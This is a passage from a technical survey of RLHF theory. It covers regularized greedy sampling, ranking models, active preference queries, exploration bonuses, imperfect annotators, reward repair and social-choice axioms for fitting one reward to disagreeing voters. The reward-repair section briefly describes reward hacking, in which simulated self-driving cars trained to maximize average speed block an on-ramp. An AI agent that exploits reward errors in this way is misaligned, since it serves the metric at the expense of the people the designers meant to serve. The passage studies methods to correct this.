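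*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can make pessimism unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best regularized policy gives each response between e^{−η} and e^η times its probability under π₀, so it cannot concentrate on responses that π₀ hardly ever produces. The paper proves that a learner can insert the plain maximum likelihood reward into the formula above and get within ε of the best regularized policy with about 1/ε comparisons, instead of the usual 1/ε². The data need to cover only the best regularized policy.

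The counterexample does not satisfy this condition if π₀ can produce all four responses. The best regularized policy then gives each of them a positive probability, so the data would have to cover the gap between a₂ and a₃. The limit on the probabilities is also loose when the penalty is weak. It is a factor of 2.7 for η = 1 but 22,000 for η = 10. Wu and colleagues' regret bound for online learning is proportional to e^η.

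### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often rank K responses instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. A response with reward r is chosen with probability exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

To estimate θ from rankings, one can either maximize the likelihood of the whole rankings or, as was done for InstructGPT, split each ranking of K items into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting "keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking". For example, if a person ranks a above b and b above c, the preference for a over c is not an independent observation.

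Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge at the rate √((d + log(1/δ))/n) for fixed K, where n is now the number of rankings. Splitting rankings into pairs does not bias the estimate, because the Plackett–Luce model implies Bradley–Terry probabilities for every pair. Their bound for the full-likelihood estimate is worse by a factor of K², but they suspect their analysis is loose, since that estimate has the smaller variance in large samples.

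The difference is easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good. The table shows how many independent pairwise comparisons contain as much information as one ranking.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Value with full likelihood | Value after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting thus requires about 6% more rankings for K = 4 and 14% more for K = 9. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had the smaller error, by a wider margin for K = 9 than for K = 4. They assume that K is small and cite a recommendation that people rank no more than seven options. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the developers of Starling, an early family of open models, used the full ranking loss.

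### Comparing whole trajectories

A person can also compare two sequences of actions by their total reward. The total is linear in the summed features, so the same logistic regression applies to differences between these sums.

In the corridor with the two wall features, going left three times gives (3, 0) and going right three times gives (0, 1). The total rewards are 0.3 and 1, so a person prefers going right with probability 67%. Repeating this comparison determines only the difference between the right wall's weight and three times the left wall's weight. Separating the two weights requires another pair, such as right–left–left and left–left–left. These hit the left wall once and three times, and neither hits the right wall, so comparing them determines the left wall's weight.

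The error bound has the same form as before, but the reward gap between two trajectories can be H times as large as the gap between two actions, so 1/γ can grow exponentially with H. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute every policy's expected total features and choose a policy pessimistically, which gives the same kind of guarantee.

Alternatively, a person may compare two actions by Q⋆, the value of taking each action and then acting optimally. If Q⋆ is linear, the regression estimates its weights directly, and a greedy policy works well when the data cover all feature directions. With poor coverage, pessimism is difficult because it needs a lower bound on the value of every policy, and the comparisons provide information only about Q⋆.

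The same approach covers inverse reinforcement learning, where a person demonstrates a trajectory and the learner treats it as that person's choice among all possible trajectories. In this setting, Zhu and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the number of possible trajectories. The three-cell corridor has 8, but with thirty moves it would have about a billion.

### Using differences when ratings are available

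When annotators give numerical ratings, the learner can fit either the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings for the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches when each rating is a linear reward plus an unknown amount that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose hard prompts lead to both longer responses and lower ratings. A regression on the ratings may attribute the effect of difficulty to length. Taking differences between responses to the same prompt removes this effect. But if length varies a lot between prompts and very little within them, it also removes most of the information about the weight on length. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for linear rewards. Taking differences removes the bias but can increase the variance, depending on how much the features vary among responses to the same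 prompt.

### Linear rewards in 2026

Theorists still assume known features and linear rewards. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes both for a learner that collects new comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) assumes two rewards linear in the same features and requires the feature differences to span the whole space. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* makes a similar assumption, which rules out directions about which the comparisons provide no information.

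*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, from January 2026, uses the linear reward to study whether a policy trained on n prompts also does well on new ones. Human comparisons play no part in the analysis, because the learner observes the true reward of every response. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | s)·exp(θᵀφ(s, a)), and training maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. After scaling the penalty to 1, the gradient of this objective is

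V(θ)(θ⋆ − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance of the features among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If V(θ) is always invertible, the gradient is zero only at θ⋆, so training can recover the true weights exactly. The paper proves that this happens with high probability once n is of order d/s², up to logarithms, where s is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the expected covariance. Exact recovery from finitely many prompts is possible only because the rewards contain no noise.

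The main theorem covers the case where V is not invertible, assuming that every feature vector lies within a distance of order 1/n of the space that V spans. The bound on the loss is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. The paper describes this bound as independent of d, but its constant contains the inverse of V's smallest positive eigenvalue. If V spans r directions and feature vectors have length at most L, the eigenvalues add up to at most L², so the smallest positive one is at most L²/r. The bound is therefore at least of order √(r/n). If the features vary in all d directions, it has the same √(d/n) dependence as the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

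The paper's bound for gradient ascent matches the 1/√n rate only after n² steps with the full gradient, or n⁴ steps with one random prompt at a time. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. According to the paper, its bounds may not capture the risks when human preferences are complex and nonlinear, and people who ignore this in safety-critical applications could underestimate alignment errors.

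## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A learner that can choose its comparisons could avoid the failure in Zhu and colleagues' counterexample by requesting comparisons of a₂ and a₃ more often. The benefit of choosing comparisons depends on what the learner is meant to learn and how noisy the answers are.

### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between predicting which of two new options has the higher linear utility wᵀφ(x) and finding w itself. The m features are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In passive learning, the learner receives random pairs from an unknown distribution and makes predictions about further pairs from the same distribution.

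Suppose first that people always prefer the option with the higher utility. Their answer then depends only on the sign of wᵀΔ, where Δ is the difference between the two feature vectors, so each weight vector w splits the possible differences with a plane through the origin. A weight vector that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the pairs matches n random answers with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and planes can split n points in only about nᵐ different ways. So with enough answers, a learner that picks any weights consistent with them is unlikely to pick bad ones. The bound is of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε answers for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For m = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,300, ignoring constants.

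The guarantee fails if the noise is continuous at zero, as in the Bradley–Terry model, where the preference probability approaches 1/2 as the utilities approach each other. If a distribution always produces the same pair, with a utility gap of 0.01, people pick the better option 50.25% of the time, and the learner needs about 100,000 answers to identify it with 95% confidence. Ge and colleagues derive a lower bound that is exponential in 1/ε, but their argument also shows that no number of answers that depends only on m, ε and δ is enough for every distribution, because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

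This result depends on how they measure error. Misranking two nearly equal options counts as a full mistake, although choosing the wrong one loses only 0.01. The guarantee also returns if near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues show that polynomially many answers are enough under Bradley–Terry noise if the features have a bounded density and are well spread in all directions. (The written proof bounds the share of near-ties by a quantity that exceeds 1 for small gaps, but this is easy to repair.)

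Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose people compare laptops by speed and battery life, and in every pair one laptop is better in both respects. Everyone prefers that laptop whatever the weights, so the answers are trivial to predict but cannot distinguish w = (1, 0) from w = (0, 1). These vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 ≈ 0.71 away from one of them.

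Bradley–Terry noise makes the same pairs informative. When one laptop is better by 0.5 in speed and 0.1 in battery life, people choose it 62% of the time if they care only about speed and 52% if they care only about battery life. The learner can infer the weights from how often people choose the worse laptop, provided the pairs differ in enough directions. Because all the information comes from people's mistakes, this works only if the noise model is right.

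### Finding the weights by binary search

A learner that chooses its own pairs does not have this problem. With two features, the weights are (w, 1 − w). To test whether w exceeds some number c, the learner asks about two options whose feature difference is (1 − c, −c). The difference in utility is

(1 − c)w − c(1 − w) = w − c,

so people prefer the first option exactly when w > c. Starting from c = 1/2, each answer halves the interval that contains w.

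For m features, Ge and colleagues repeat this search along each of the m − 1 dimensions of the set of possible weights. They need about m log(√m/ε) questions to find w to within ε. For m = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 45 questions.

If the answers are noisy, the algorithm asks each question many times and follows the majority. A nearly tied vote means that w is close to the boundary being tested, so the algorithm stops searching in that dimension. In the same example, it has to detect a preference of 50.8%, which takes about 400,000 independent answers to each question under the Bradley–Terry model with a 5% overall chance of failure.

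Under Bradley–Terry noise, the formula that Ge and colleagues derive gives about m/ε² repetitions per question, or m²/ε² answers in total, up to logarithms. They instead state a total of about √m/ε and conclude that active learning needs far fewer answers than passive regression. But passive regression needs only about m/ε² answers if the pairs cover all directions well. With noisy answers, their algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller number of answers, and its benefit is that it does not depend on a good supply of pairs.

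The algorithm also needs two real options for every feature difference it tests, which is hard to arrange when the options are texts. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) ask about imagined outcomes instead. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first write a short list of reward features for a task, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of lockdowns in a pandemic. The researchers then draw random feature totals for imaginary episodes and ask which of two episodes is better.

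When answers are noise-free, the method considers pairs for which the remaining weight vectors predict different answers, and picks the one whose predicted difference in reward varies most. A pair scores 8 if the vectors put this difference between −3 and 5, but 0 if they put it between 1 and 10,000, because they then all predict the same answer. In three simulated tasks, the resulting linear rewards ranked trajectories more accurately than reward functions that a language model wrote directly. They did at least as well as rewards learned from comparisons of actual trajectories, although the true rewards could be nonlinear.

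### Optimism with one bit per round

An agent that acts while it learns has to find the weights, as the binary search does, but also avoid losing too much reward along the way. In *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the learner chooses two policies in each round, runs each for one episode, and finds out only which trajectory a person prefers. Its regret is the average shortfall of the two policies, summed over rounds. The score of a trajectory is linear in d known features of the whole trajectory. These features need not be sums over steps; one might indicate whether the agent ever returned to its starting point.

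LSVI-UCB adds its bonus to the value of a single action. A comparison provides information only about a difference, so here the learner measures the uncertainty of pairs. Let φ(π) be the expected features of policy π, which the learner can compute if it knows the transition probabilities. Logistic regression estimates the weights, and a matrix V built from past feature differences takes the place of Λ. In each round the learner

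1. keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the ellipsoid around the estimated weights,
2. picks the two remaining policies with the largest √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z = φ(π₁) − φ(π₂).

Suppose V is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and three policies remain, with features (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The uncertainty is 0.81 for the first and second policies, 0.28 for the second and third, and 1.05 for the first and third, so the learner runs the first and third.

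As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the best policy stays in the set. Any other remaining policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the ellipsoid's radius times the uncertainty of the pair they form. The chosen pair is at least as uncertain, so whenever the loss is large, the comparison is informative, as in a linear bandit. Summing over T rounds gives regret of order κd√T.

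### Why large reward gaps are expensive

The factor κ is the same quantity as 1/γ in the bounds for recorded comparisons. It grows like e^R, where R is the largest possible reward gap, and is about 22,000 for R = 10. The radius of the ellipsoid depends on κ because the learner observes how often people prefer an option and has to convert that frequency into a reward gap.

Suppose two responses are better than a reference response by 8 and by 10. In 10,000 comparisons, people would choose the reference about three times over the first response and less than once over the second. Telling the two responses apart this way takes thousands of comparisons, even though they differ by 2. Large gaps are common when a question has a single correct answer.

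A KL penalty can make the dependence worse. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues analyse VPO, an algorithm that favours reward estimates with a high optimal value. Its regret grows as √T but contains the factor exp(2r_max + r_max/β), where r_max bounds the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000. They attribute this type of dependence to a fixed sampling distribution. A different procedure avoids it, but its regret grows faster with T, as T^{(β+1)/(β+2)} for bandits without features, which is T^{2/3} for β = 1.

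*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the first bound that is polynomial in the reward range, where earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, changes which responses people compare. Many earlier algorithms take the second response from the original model or another weaker policy. Once the trained model is much better, it wins almost every comparison, and people's choices no longer show which of its responses are best. If people compare the two responses in the example directly, they prefer the better one 88% of the time.

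SE-POPO therefore replaces the opponent at intervals. In each phase, the second response comes from a fixed policy, and the policy the algorithm learns in that phase becomes the next opponent. The exploration bonus is the estimated probability of beating the opponent, where earlier methods used the estimated reward. Let y′ be the opponent's response, y the learner's and y* the best one. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

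r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where R_max is the reward range. A small error in preference probabilities then implies a small loss in reward, with a factor that is only linear in R_max. If y is more than 1 better than y′, the inequality may not hold, but the next opponent will be much stronger. This can happen only about R_max times before the opponent is close to the best.

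The algorithm slightly modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) as the reward, where π₀ is the reference policy, and maximizes the likelihood of people's choices. The subroutine POPO, which runs within each phase, adds the bonus to this objective.

### How a KL penalty can replace a bonus

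The KL penalty has an advantage too, because it can make optimism unnecessary. The online algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws one response in each round from the current policy and the other from π₀. It then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and moves to the best regularized policy for this estimate, without an exploration bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength 1/η, regret against the best regularized policy is of order e^η log T.

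The penalty keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under π₀, so the learner, unlike a greedy agent at the left wall of the corridor, is guaranteed to keep trying every response. With η = 1, a response wrongly estimated to be poor keeps at least 37% of its original probability, so the data will eventually correct the error.

The penalty also keeps the loss from small errors very low. Suppose π₀ gives equal probability to two responses with rewards 0.6 and 0.5, and η = 1. The best regularized policy chooses the better response 52.5% of the time. If the learner estimates the gap as −0.1 instead of 0.1, it chooses that response 47.5% of the time, and its regularized value is only 0.005 below the best. With the same estimate but no penalty, a greedy learner would always choose the worse response and lose 0.1. With the penalty, halving the error by estimating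 the gap as 0 cuts the loss to a quarter, 0.00125.

The loss is thus roughly proportional to the squared error. In a linear model, the uncertainties sum to about √(dT), but their squares sum to only about d log T, as in the bandit argument, so the regret is logarithmic.

The regret is low partly because the target is easier, since even the best regularized policy in the example chooses the worse response 47.5% of the time. Large rewards also remain a problem, because the factor e^η in the bound becomes e^{ηR} when rewards range from 0 to R.

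Several papers extend this result. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that a greedy learner's total regret can stay below a constant for any number of rounds, under conditions that rule out arbitrarily small positive losses. The probability of a mistake then falls exponentially with the number of rounds. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves logarithmic regret for a whole family of penalties, but its learner is optimistic and observes rewards directly. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) assumes that the features vary in every direction and leaves open whether greedy sampling keeps its low regret under weaker conditions.

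### A bonus from past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) returns to an explicit bonus. Its method, DEPO, applies the elliptical uncertainty to language models. DEPO represents each response by the average last-layer activations of a frozen model, reduced to 512 dimensions by a random projection. If ψ is the feature difference between two responses and V is the matrix of past differences, the bonus is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). DEPO adds this bonus to the estimated reward gap inside POPO's exploration term, so comparisons whose feature differences point in new directions count as more promising.

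The theorem assumes linear rewards and bounds the shortfall in preference probability. The exploration part of the bound is e^{O(S)}d√T in general, where S is the maximum length of the weight vector, so the exponential dependence on the reward scale remains. If the average of ψψᵀ has no eigenvalue below γ in any round, the bound becomes e^{O(S)}√d(√(T/γ) + 1/γ²). Up to logarithms, this is never better than the general bound, although the paper presents it as an improvement. The paper also assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1. Therefore γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

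The experiments are more encouraging. The table compares DEPO with DPO, POPO and XPO (another DPO variant with an optimistic bonus) after three rounds of training. The first two columns are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with a reward model in place of human judges. The other columns give the percentage of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on its first attempt. For this model, the preferred program was the one that passed more tests.

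| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on Alpaca prompts | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 91.2 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 91.6 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 92.8 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO's lead over POPO is clearest on easy and medium programming problems. The difference in win rate on Alpaca prompts is within the reported margins of error. The implementation also differs from the theory in that it evaluates the bonus only on pairs it has already collected, to save computation. For these pairs, the bonus does not depend on the policy, so it changes only how strongly each recorded response affects training.

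Another experiment in the paper supports the argument behind SE-POPO. The average reward on Alpaca prompts was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the original model.

### Several imperfect sources

So far, all answers have come from one consistent utility. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources, such as annotators or reward models. In each episode, all the sources judge the same pair of trajectories, one from the learner and one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over K episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference.

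With linear rewards and known transitions, their algorithm has regret of order d(√(K/M) + ω). For K = 10,000 episodes and M = 4 sources, the two terms are equal at ω = 50, which is an average deviation of half a percentage point per episode. If ω is larger, adding sources hardly improves the guarantee.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order ω. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers at random. The sources stay within the allowed deviation, but the learner cannot tell which action is better and loses about ω/2 in total by guessing. A source that is always off by five percentage points has ω = 0.05K, so the worst-case regret is proportional to K.

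Pooling all answers can be much worse. A biased answer in a rarely sampled direction moves the estimate a lot, and an ellipsoid that allows only for random noise may then exclude the true weights. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which an optimistic learner using such an ellipsoid has regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 in the example. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about at the time, so a few biased answers cannot dominate the estimate. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance.

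If the transitions are unknown, the bound has an extra term of order √(H²d_P³K), where d_P is the number of transition features. Adding sources does not reduce this term, because they all judge the same trajectory and provide no new data on transitions. For H = d_P = 10, this term alone exceeds the trivial bound K for the first 100,000 episodes.

### Repairing a reward function

A designer often has a reward function that is mostly right but has some errors. In a traffic simulation, for example, rewarding average speed makes self-driving cars block an on-ramp so that no one can merge in front of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to learn a correction g, which they add to the designer's reward. In each round of their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), they train a policy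 on the corrected reward, and people compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy. The trained policy's trajectories show which errors in the reward it currently exploits, and the reference trajectories provide a contrast.

The training loss adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. The first applies when the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, and it keeps g close to zero for both trajectories. The second applies when the original ranking is wrong, and it keeps g close to zero only for the preferred trajectory, so lowering the reward of the other trajectory corrects the ranking with the least penalty. Both penalties fade over time, in case the original reward is wrong in other ways.

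The regret guarantee assumes that a trajectory's total reward is linear in known features. It covers a version of PBRR that uses its usual pair only if that pair has at least 1/C₁ of the largest uncertainty. Otherwise, it switches to the most uncertain pair, which is the one the method of Pacchiano and colleagues would choose. The regret of this version is at most about C₁ times the bound for their method.

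The experiments do not need this assumption. They use neural networks for g and mostly nonlinear true rewards, and they turn off the switch to the most uncertain pair, so the regret bound does not apply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the experiments are covered by another theorem, which states that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. But that theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on regret, while the experiments use noisy preferences based on total reward.

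In four simulated tasks, with three random seeds each, PBRR matched or outperformed every baseline by the end of training. The baselines included methods that learn a reward from scratch and one that learns a correction. After two updates, PBRR was clearly ahead in three tasks and matched the best baseline in traffic control. It still matched or outperformed the baselines when the reference policy was randomly initialized. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in a task about insulin doses for diabetes patients.

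## One linear reward for people who disagree

The earlier guarantees treat differences between people's judgments as noise or bias around a single utility. But people may also disagree because they value different things. One person may want short responses and another detailed ones, and collecting more comparisons only makes this disagreement clearer. When a developer fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, the fitting method determines how their utilities are combined.

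In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a model they call linear social choice. Each candidate represents a prompt with a response and has a known feature vector x. Each voter has their own weights and ranks all candidates without error by the resulting linear utility. The learner is given the complete rankings but not the weights. It has to choose a single weight vector θ, and the reward θᵀx then ranks the candidates for everyone.

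A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. If three candidates have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the one with value 1 can never come first or last. Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some θ produces it without ties. They assume every voter's ranking is feasible.

### Two conditions

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by the conditions they satisfy. Ge and colleagues apply two of these conditions to rewards:

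- **Pareto optimality.** If every voter ranks x above y, the reward ranks x above y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some feasible ranking agrees with a strict majority of voters on every pair, the reward produces that ranking.

The second condition, majority consistency, does not always apply, because majorities can form a cycle. If three voters rank x–y–z, y–z–x and z–x–y, two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Pareto optimality is the weaker condition, and every standard voting rule satisfies it when any ranking is allowed, whereas only some satisfy majority consistency.

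### A unanimous preference reversed

Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both conditions. In the example by Ge and colleagues, there are three candidates, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and each has a nearby copy. The copies of a and b are at (2 − ε, 1) and (1 − ε, 1), and the copy of c is at (−δε, ε), where 0 < δ < 1 and ε is small. (The published proof puts this last copy at (−ε, δε), where the first group below would rank it under c. The position used here repairs the argument.)

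Two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 1), and the other third have weights (−1, 0). The table gives the utilities and the fitted reward for δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

| Candidate | Features | Utility, two thirds of voters | Utility, one third of voters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.938 |
| copy of a | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.933 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.474 |
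| copy of b | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.470 |
| copy of c | (−0.005, 0.01) | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the copy of c to c, but the fitted reward ranks the copy lower. This also violates majority consistency, because the first group's ranking is feasible and agrees with a majority on every pair.

The fitted weights are easiest to find when the copies lie exactly on the originals. Each comparison among a, b and c then appears four times, and comparing a candidate with its own copy adds only a constant to the loss, so it is enough to fit a, b and c. The reward of c is always 0. On each of the three pairs, two thirds of the voters prefer the candidate that comes first in the alphabet. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows that the best reward for b is halfway between those of a and c. If b has reward t and a has reward 2t, then

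σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3,

which gives t ≈ 0.47. The only weights that produce these rewards are (0.47, 0). For ε = 0.01 the fit moves slightly, to (0.463, 0.011).

The second weight is nearly zero because rankings omit how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. For the first group, b is ahead of c by 2 and a is ahead of b by only 1, but the fit makes these gaps equal. Of the fifteen pairs, the one from which the second feature's value could be learned is c and its copy, which are almost identical. Ranking them correctly would require the second weight to be more than half the first. This would lower the loss on that pair by only about 0.001 and raise the loss on the other pairs by several times that amount. More data would not help, since the learner already has every voter's complete ranking.

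The reversed pair matters little in itself, because both groups lose only 0.005 if they get c instead of its copy. But the same weights apply to responses outside the data. A new response with features (−0.5, 1) would be worth 0.5 to every voter, but its fitted reward would be −0.22, well below c's.

The fitted weights also equal about 0.01 times the majority's weights minus 0.45 times the minority's. A policy trained on this reward would give the majority's utility almost no weight and work against the minority's. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, a linear reward matches the voters' shared preferences in every direction of feature space only if it is a combination of their utilities with non-negative coefficients.

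### Why other losses fail too

Suppose that whenever a voter ranks x above y, the fit adds a loss ℓ(r(y) − r(x)). Ge and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 3.1, that minimizing the total loss violates both conditions for some voters and candidates if

- ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), and
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

This covers the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model, the hinge loss and the exponential loss. The proof for the usual increasing losses uses the same six candidates and adjusts δ and the two group sizes to the loss.

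Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four candidates are enough and explain the cause. With a single voter, pointing θ in the voter's own direction puts every pair in the right order, and lengthening it brings the Bradley–Terry loss as close to zero as we like. When voters disagree, a large reward gap on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever candidate it favours. This effectively limits the length of θ, so the fit mainly reflects comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

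An explicit limit on the length of θ can cause the same failure with just one voter. Suppose the voter has weights (0.5, 1) and ranks a = (1, 0) first, c = (−0.01, 0.01) second and b = (0, 0) last. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is very close to (1, 0), because this direction gives the largest gaps between a and the other two. The fitted reward then ranks b above c.

### When every response has its own reward

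The failure comes from fitting rewards that depend on shared weights. If each response can have any reward, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, every candidate y satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of voters who prefer y to z,

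where z runs over all candidates and comparing y with itself counts as a tie. The right side is the Borda score, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. The left side increases with r(y), so a candidate with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who prefers y′ to some z also prefers y to z. The score of y is therefore higher.

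*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this equivalence for RLHF with unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a small penalty on large rewards.

In the example, each candidate beats the others with the following average shares of the vote:

| a | copy of a | b | copy of b | copy of c | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 60% | 53% | 47% | 47% | 27% |

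The copy of c now ranks well above c. Because their feature vectors are nearly identical, a linear reward could reproduce this gap only with enormous weights, which would also create enormous gaps on the disputed pairs. Majority consistency still fails, because the copies of b and c tie even though two thirds of the voters prefer the copy of b.

The tie also depends on which candidates are in the data. If we remove c, the copy of b scores 42% and the copy of c scores 33%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which often generate many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer must choose how to measure closeness.

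A Borda score also reflects how many people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot.

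### Why majority votes are not enough

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority answer for each pair before fitting a reward. With unrestricted rewards, this produces the Copeland ranking, which orders candidates by how many others they beat by majority.

For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues show that using majority labels restores majority consistency. If a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, scaling up the reward weights that produce it brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong and incurs a loss of at least ℓ(0) on that pair.

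However, no linear rule that depends only on majorities can always satisfy Pareto optimality. The proof uses nine candidates with four features. Eight have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0). The ninth is a compromise at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Each of five voters cares mostly about one feature, ranks the candidate with +1 in that feature first, and ranks the compromise second. No candidate is the favourite of more than two voters, so the compromise beats every other candidate by majority.

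A linear reward cannot rank the compromise first. It gives the compromise at most 0.8 times the largest absolute weight, and it gives one of the other eight candidates the full amount. The rule must therefore place some other candidate above the compromise. Ge and colleagues show that, whichever candidate this is, there is a group of five voters who all rank the compromise above it, and that the majority preference on every pair is the same in each of these groups. For example, if the voters' favourite features are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, all five disagree with ranking (0, 0, 0, 1) above the compromise. If the favourites are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, all five disagree with ranking (1, 0, 0, 0) above it. Both groups can have the same majorities, so a rule that uses only majorities gives them the same ranking.

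### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues satisfy both conditions with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It

1. considers only weight vectors that rank every unanimous pair correctly,
2. puts first the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that at least one of these vectors can rank first,
3. fills the second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues to the last.

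Step 1 always leaves some vectors, because each voter's own weights rank the unanimous pairs correctly. If a feasible ranking agrees with all majorities, it is the Copeland ranking, so the rule produces it. The rule also ranks a candidate first if more than half of the voters do, and a winner stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. Computing the result requires solving on the order of m² small linear programs for m candidates.

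In the example with copies, the rule produces the first group's ranking, which puts the copy of c above c. The second group's opinions have no effect on the result, as majority consistency requires here.

The rule has two drawbacks. If two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, combining them can produce a different one. The rule also determines only the order of the candidates. Many weight vectors give the same order with different reward gaps, and RLHF with a KL penalty depends on the sizes of those gaps as well as the order.

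### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a richer class of rewards would fix the problem while still training the usual way, by loss minimization. They keep each voter's reward linear but fit a polynomial reward of degree D in the features. For every fixed D, both conditions can still fail, even with two features and three voters. This holds for strictly convex, differentiable losses that are bounded below and increasing at zero, including Bradley–Terry's.

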